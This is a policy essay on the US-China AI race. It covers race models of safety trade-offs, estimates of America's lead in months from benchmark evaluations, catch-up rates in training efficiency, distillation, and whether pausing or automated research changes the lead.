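In the formula, the rival's speed does not depend on the risks. In other models, both sides decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

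The risk a team will accept to win depends on its enmity towards the others, e, which also runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap g, and call the leader's safety level x. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below x − g, so that is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it can expect x(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

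x(1 − e) ≥ x − g, which simplifies to x ≤ g/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity (g/e), or full safety if the gap is at least as large as enmity. At maximum enmity, a gap of 0.25 gives a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a gap of 0.5 gives a 50 per cent chance. This supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because a leader with twice the gap can be twice as safe.

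Enmity matters just as much, however. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, a gap of 0.25 is enough for a 50 per cent chance of safety. The leader then gives up more than its whole lead, which the simple formula would not allow. The follower could overtake but chooses not to, because it would have to take risks that it likes even less than losing. If a country doubles its lead in a way that also doubles its rival's enmity, it is no safer.

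Extra teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are random and evenly spread, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. The race is also more dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, interprets the maximum capability as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe. If safety is very hard, even the most skilled team's lead is small compared with the time it needs for safety work.

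Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, they found openness about capabilities safer than secrecy, except when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. The findings are compatible because in the earlier model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage.

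Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive is therefore awkward for his own plan. If he is right, there is reason to want a long lead, but a short lead is also most dangerous in that kind of race. A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much effort into speed and too little into safety, so a government that exaggerates how close China is could waste the benefit of its lead.

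Both sides in a close race may still choose to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or race at any moment while safety research continues. When the firms are level, both may pause if their AI is only slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle. They race if it is far more capable than that. Racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

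The follower's behaviour is the main weakness in the case for a lead. Even if the leader uses its time to build a safe system, a disaster caused by the rival's system could still reach it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. It finds that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A wide lead helps in these cases because it makes catching up less likely. This restraint can fail when the two sides are highly hostile and the follower is capable. China is a capable follower, so its restraint depends heavily on how hostile the relationship becomes.

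*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a further reason for concern, because it links unsafe choices to falling behind. In the experiment's game, two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each. One who always develops unsafely against a safe opponent earns 121.6, but loses everything if there is a disaster. It is therefore stable for both to develop safely only if the chance of disaster is above about 52 per cent. Between 52 and 92 per cent, each player does best by matching the other, so both may be safe or both unsafe. These thresholds come from the rules of the game and are not estimates for real AI, but they show that a player can know about a serious danger and still have a reason to take the risk.

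A wide lead could make a rival give up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think sometimes happens, or make it more reckless. The rival is more likely to give up if it fears a disaster and would accept coming second, and more likely to take risks if it expects the leader to use the victory against it.

The leader can try to make second place more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when being first is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a close follower still hopes to win, while a leader far in front sees little reason to share discoveries in exchange for its rival's restraint.

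## How large is the American lead now?

In most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. In the longest-running comparison, by Epoch AI, the gap averages seven months. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

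### Turning a score into months

Researchers convert a score into months by finding the leader's first model that scored at least as high as the follower's latest model. The gap is the time between the two models' release dates.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, in August 2025. The first American model to beat Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

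The gap in points implies a lead of similar length. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about six points higher. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so six points amount to a little over five months of progress.

This result is less precise than it looks. Epoch's margin of error puts Kimi K2.6's score between 148.4 and 159.3. GPT-5 had already beaten the bottom of that range more than eight months earlier, while a score at the top would put Kimi K2.6 ahead of every American model then on the index. This range probably overstates the uncertainty about the lead, since some errors would shift the American scores in the same direction.

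Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so a small difference in score can change the measured gap by months. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out two weeks before Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.7 points lower. GPT-5 had narrowly beaten GLM-5.1's score, which put GLM-5.1 eight months behind instead of five.

The measured lead also depends on whether the count starts from the follower's model or the leader's. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025. The first American model to score that much was the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only a month earlier, after a preview in September. But o1 scored 142.7, and on Epoch's scores, Chinese developers did not reach that level until July 2025, seven months after OpenAI, with a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series. A leader deciding whether to pause needs the lead counted from its own model, because that is how long its rival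 will take to build what the leader has now, but nobody can calculate it until the rival has caught up.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, for a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. (China Daily is a state newspaper.)

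A small percentage gap between two models' scores can still mean a lag of many months. Kimi K2.6 scored only 4 per cent lower than GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index but was five months behind. On the scale the US government uses, a Chinese model that was eight months behind scored 37 per cent lower than the leader. The percentage gap depends mostly on where a scale starts and how far apart it places the models.

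### What the government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. The tests used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability rating and each task a difficulty rating, and the model's chance of solving the task depends on the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model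 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models on cyber tasks in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

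AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network without human help, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even when new, so "four to seven months" understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they resemble real hacking more closely than the short tasks do.

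GLM-5.2 looks closer still on a different set of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same score-to-months method to the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Z.ai itself claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. Estimates for GLM-5.2 therefore range from two months to seven, depending on who chose the tests and what the tests measured.

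### Why the lead may be larger than it looks

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks and choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 81 and V4 Pro scored 74.

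A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found the same pattern in a larger collection of results. Public benchmarks underestimated the gap between open and closed models, which was almost twice as large on private ones.

Some tests have also become too easy to show how far apart the leading models are. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and four other leading models all scored between 95 and 100 per cent on three sets of school mathematics problems. By contrast, on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.

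Distillation may have a similar effect, if a distilled model does well on common tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most discussed case. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

A week later, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 41 attempts. The best American models did so in about 20 of 41.

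The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects these results to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The results fit that accusation but do not prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills. The assessment was also preliminary and used few tests. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

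The largest unknown is what American companies have not released. ChinaTalk allows two months for this, but that figure may need to grow. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that automated AI research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public.

### Why it may be smaller

Chinese companies can keep models private too. Many estimates of the American lead cover only open-weight models, because outsiders can download and test them. In May 2026, Anthropic noted that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from publishing their best work. If so, estimates based on open models will increasingly exaggerate the lead.

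This was not yet a large problem in the spring of 2026. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model, on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6, and Qwen scored 1.4 points lower than Kimi on Epoch's index. A Chinese laboratory could still have had a better model that it kept secret.

Testers may also fail to get the best performance from Chinese models. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not search for the best settings and prompts for them. The LessWrong analysis points out that people often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's results.

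There is stronger evidence that the lead is larger than it looks than that it is smaller. Changing the tests increased DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag from two months to eight, and no error that exaggerates the lead has been shown to have as large an effect. Estimates of three or four months therefore deserve less weight than estimates of six to eight.

### Is the gap closing?

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were three months behind closed models on average, or about 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points. At the recent rate of progress, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, so the four-month estimate may be too low.

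The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect measure of America's lead over China. American companies publish open-weight models too, as OpenAI did in August 2025, and these can narrow the gap without China catching up.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, has two newer estimates. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimated more generally that China's best models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier.

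| Period or date | Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | 3 on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | 4 on average |
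| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, general | 6.5 |

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from the first half of 2026. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, and CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months to six. On Epoch's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind when it came out in November 2025, and its Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the following April.

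That trend does not seem to have lasted. Epoch's October estimate for cyber tasks is at the top of AISI's July range, although the two used different tests. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, forecast that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American companies were making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June, the best American model led GLM-5.2 by only nine points, but some of the increase may come from a later change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

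People also disagree about the size of the lead. An October article in the Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reports researchers' estimates of three to six months.

Taken together, the estimates fit a stable gap better than a shrinking or growing one. The latest estimates of six to seven months are close to Epoch's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025. In between, the gap shrank when a strong Chinese model came out and grew when American companies responded. It may have started to widen in autumn 2026, but several more Chinese releases are needed to tell a new trend from a few slow months.

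Anthropic's goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead of six and a half months would have to nearly double to reach the lower figure and almost quadruple to reach the higher one. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models brings it only to eight or nine months. Of all the measured gaps, only the 14-month maximum in Epoch's series falls within Anthropic's range. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

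## How fast do rivals catch up, and does it depend on the leader?

Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones even though American companies have far more compute. One reason is that a company that reaches the same level of capability a year later has better methods and data, so it needs less compute than the first company did.

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls each year. At a catch-up rate of 10, a training run that takes 100,000 chips this year would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after.

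### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues made in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. Reasoning models such as o1 get much of their ability from post-training, so the estimate is probably too low for recent years.

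The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Aaron Scher, who wrote it, also co-wrote MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He set thresholds every 5 points on the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he kept the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He plotted these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the catch-up rate at that threshold. At 30 points, for example, he fitted the line to five models, and the compute needed fell about 17-fold a year.

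Other thresholds gave very different results. The rate was 9 at 20 points, 210 at 25 points and 30,000 at 45 points. At 50 points it was 2, but that line ran through just two models, released five weeks apart. Scher's figure of 16 is the median, and his figure of 60 is an average (57 before rounding) weighted by his own judgement. He gave less weight to the lowest thresholds, partly because developers no longer make or test very weak models, and none to thresholds of 50 and above. Without the 45-point threshold, the same weights give an average of about 25, so the top of his range depends heavily on that threshold.

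That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher points out that training did not become ten times more efficient in that time.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that inefficient models like Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model were driving the results. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. Shah withdrew the objection, but he still thought the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable. He also suspected that newer models do better partly because developers tune them to benchmarks. Even so, he agreed that 3 is too low.

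Higher running costs can offset some of the saving in training. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about an eleventh of the training compute and did better on tests, which fits a rate of nearly 60. But it is a reasoning model that writes far more text before it answers. Scher estimates that running it through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model, which is also a factor of 11. He thinks this matters little for catastrophic risks, because the compute for one successful cyberattack costs so little anyway. It matters more to a government that wants millions of copies working at once.

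Scher's overall belief is that the rate is about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 200. He expected that by September 2026 somebody would match a recent DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training compute. Shah predicted a thirteenth, so the two were not far apart. (Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates the index, which makes their forecasts hard to settle.)

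Ho has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he put the rate at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy to show long-run trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho wrote with Shah and others, also found a median of about tenfold using a method like Scher's, though individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

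Prices suggest a lower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. But this is the cost of running models, which can fall more slowly than the cost of training them, as the two Qwen models show. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still gave the published range as 3 to 60. Ten is a reasonable central figure, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

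### From the catch-up rate to a lag

A simple model turns the catch-up rate into months. Suppose that the leader has R times as much training compute as its rival, that compute grows g-fold a year on both sides, and that the catch-up rate is c. The leader reaches a new level of capability today with an amount of compute C. After t years, that level needs only C/cᵗ. By then the rival's compute has grown from C/R to (C/R)·gᵗ. The rival catches up when it has as much as it needs:

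(C/R)·gᵗ = C/cᵗ

This simplifies to (g·c)ᵗ = R, so the lag in years is

t = ln R / ln(g·c)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year. A fair guess for R is 10. Astral Codex Ten gives that figure for the whole American advantage, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

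The table shows the lag for each catch-up rate when R is 10 and g is 5. It also shows the R needed for a lead of t years, which is (g·c)ᵗ.

| Catch-up rate | Where it comes from | Lag if R = 10 | R needed for 12 months | R needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Scher's and Epoch AI's ranges | 12 months | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 10 months | 15 | 225 |
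| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 7 months | 50 | 2,500 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 6 months | 80 | 6,400 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 5 months | 300 | 90,000 |
| 200 | High end of Scher's range | 4 months | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The disputed catch-up rate has only a modest effect on the present lag. Raising the rate 20-fold, from 3 to 60, only halves the lag, and the extreme rates of 2 and 200 give lags of 12 and 4 months. Epoch AI's best guess for the rate gives 7 months, the same as the average measured gap. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers estimate the catch-up rate partly from Chinese models, and R is only a rough figure.

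The rate matters much more, however, for anyone who wants a much longer lead. A 24-month lead requires 225 times the rival's compute at a rate of 3, and 6,400 times at a rate of 16. Each doubling of R adds about three months to the lead at a rate of 3 and about two months at a rate of 10. If the rate is 10, Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would require a 50-fold to 2,500-fold advantage. The lower figure is five times the present advantage. The upper one is hard to imagine unless China lost nearly all of its advanced chips.

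### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes that the rival's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. If China's compute stopped growing while America's continued to grow 5-fold a year, the lag at a catch-up rate of 10 would rise from 7 months to 12. A year later R would be 50, and the lag would be 20 months. Slower growth in the rival's compute can therefore keep lengthening the lag, which a one-off increase in the leader's compute cannot do.

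The lag would be even longer if better methods help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient when compute was increased 30-fold. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a country that could not increase its compute would miss some of it. The evidence is indirect because the experiments were tiny and the researchers had to extrapolate to models 100,000 times larger.

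The rival must also know the best methods. If the leader has secret methods that make its training ten times as efficient, the effect is the same as raising R from 10 to 100, and at a catch-up rate of 10 the lag doubles from 7 months to 14. The rival also needs time to train. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

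The formula's least safe assumption is that the catch-up rate is constant, meaning that methods improve at the same speed whatever the leader does. If many of the improvements come from the leader, the rate will fall when the leader slows down.

### What followers get from the leader

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower learns is that something is possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, although they knew only the outlines of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

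A rival can also learn what to work on from the leader's success. *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 essay on Chinese AI from AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek's founder had been considering ideas ranging from nuclear fusion to air taxis.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe AI progress as a series of episodes in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. In their tests, an open model took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the later era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, an open model matched Claude Opus 4.5 in under five months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each new era. That trend is based on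 only three eras, and it is affected by which leading model the count starts from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, kept its lead over open models for six months. Epoch AI's broader comparison does not show a steady decline in catch-up time.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but this probably helps the United States more than it helps China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Open-weight models may also help America more than China at the frontier. The best American models are closed, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs, along with papers explaining how they work, so American companies can copy any improvement, as can other Chinese companies.

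Distillation helps the follower more clearly, though it passes on narrow skills more easily than broad ability, especially to a small model. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and 62 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 97 and 71.5 per cent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent on the mathematics but only 34 per cent on the science.

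Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not ten-fold. In the formula, with a catch-up rate of 10, a three-fold reduction shortens the follower's lag by a little over three months, and a five-fold reduction shortens it by about five. If Epoch's estimate is right, distillation could account for a large part of China's ability to stay within seven months of the leader.

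Others doubt that distillation helps so much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000, too few to make much difference to its next model. MiniMax and Moonshot together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), enough to improve their post-training noticeably. But copied answers can also make a model worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Interconnects does not consider distillation crucial to these companies and doubts that anyone could easily express its benefit in months.

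Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successful attempts. Another model's answers can serve as examples to get it started, but it has to learn the rest from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any starting examples, which worked but was less efficient. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, Beren expects they would pay Chinese experts to write the examples, as American companies pay experts now. That would be slower and more expensive, but he doesn't think it would hold them back much.

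Distillation has spread since Anthropic's report. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November 2026, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Much of this use involves small models for particular jobs, such as factory tasks, so it does not show how much the best Chinese models depend on American ones. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* is more relevant to frontier models. It describes a deliberate effort in Chinese research to copy American models' step-by-step reasoning, and work on avoiding detection.

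A rival can also use the leader's models as research tools. Anthropic bars the use of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in China, but *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a grey market of middlemen who sell access. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Thorbecke that fears that all these accounts were being used for distillation were probably overblown, since many belong to students and professors who want the best tools. Such use may still help China catch up, because an engineer in Beijing who writes code faster with Claude Code gets some of the benefit of the American lead without copying the model.

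A rival could end a lead at once, however large R was, by stealing the trained parameters of the leader's best model. The rival would then have the same model but would still need chips to run it, so a leader with more compute could run more copies.

### Would a slower leader slow its rivals?

If followers rely on the leader for methods, data and tools, each month the leader delays should shorten its lead by less than a month, so k would be below 1.

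The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, relies on this in its case for pacing American companies before any agreement with China. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Taking 12 months to close a lead of 4 to 8 months implies a k between one third and two thirds. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be about twice as far behind with nobody to follow suggests a similar figure.

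If k is 0.5, a leader that is seven months ahead and insists on staying one month ahead could pause for safety work for 12 months instead of six. However, the AI Futures Project does not show how it arrived at its estimate. It wrote its proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative.

The AI Futures Project also argues for pacing because of the risk of theft. It thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out hackers working for a foreign government, so China may steal superhuman AI almost immediately if the companies race to build it. Slowing down to improve security first might give them a larger lead when it matters.

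Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, published a rough breakdown of what different factors had contributed to the model's capabilities. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, concludes that if something like his breakdown is right, slowing American companies would probably also slow open models in the rest of the world. But the essay calls its own argument speculation and does not claim to know how confident Leech is in his estimates. It suggests that researchers should measure how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

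Several observers think China's progress depends less on the leader than Americans assume. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, and that Chinese companies had made real innovations of their own. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. These judgements concern the causes of past progress and don't show how fast the same companies would move if nobody were ahead of them.

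ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with Claude, and that it would be difficult to truly surpass Claude that way. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Whatever the reason, the ban means ByteDance would lose less than its Chinese competitors if American companies stopped releasing better models. If others follow its example, k will move closer to 1.

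A short pause may also use up more of a lead than these estimates suggest. A leader that stops developing new models still sells its existing ones. In the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's plan, American companies would have to devote all their compute to serving customers. A Chinese company seven months behind could keep learning from those models until it had nearly matched them. So k might be close to 1 in the first months of a pause and fall later, when there was little left to copy. In that case a six-month pause would use up most of a seven-month lead, and the follower's dependence on the leader would slow it down only when little of the lead was left.

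A leader could keep followers from copying its models by withdrawing them from sale, but it would lose the revenue. It could also develop new models in secret, and *America First* points out that releasing models more slowly does not have to slow research much. Secrecy would preserve the lead by giving followers no new models to copy, but it would not give safety researchers more time, because the company would still build dangerous systems as early as it would have otherwise.

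### Could automated research make a small lead grow?

The opposing argument is that leads will last longer in future because the leader will use its compute to do the research itself. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of the models they release, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports of OpenAI in 2024 and, more recently, of MiniMax and Z.ai. A company with more compute can test its ideas at the scale where they will have to work. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

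So far this has not given American companies a growing lead, perhaps because the best ideas spread quickly. Automating AI research could change that, because a company could run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers, while its rivals would have weaker models and fewer chips to run them on. Rivals also couldn't distil the model if the company didn't release it.

Some people expect automating AI R&D to cause a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no extra chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that extremely dangerous capabilities might then appear very suddenly. Whether it happens depends on r, the return to research effort. Each time the total effort so far doubles, software becomes 2ʳ times as efficient. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles how much AI research the same chips can do, so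 the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

An intelligence explosion would lengthen the lead in months only if the rival went through it more slowly than the leader. If the rival went through the same explosion at the same speed seven months later, it would still be seven months behind, though the difference in capability during those months could be enormous. Suppose the leader covers some stretch of progress in six months, and the rival has a tenth as many AI researchers and copies nothing. If ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, the rival needs 60 months and falls another 54 months behind. If they make progress only twice as fast, because much research has to happen in sequence, the rival needs 12 months and falls another six months behind.

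The second case may be closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that the difficulty of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results could limit what even millions of virtual researchers achieve. Ho also thinks that if better methods help mostly at larger scale, software cannot improve very fast without more training compute. He notes that published estimates of r fall both above and below 1, and according to Epoch AI, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he once did. He still puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15 per cent.

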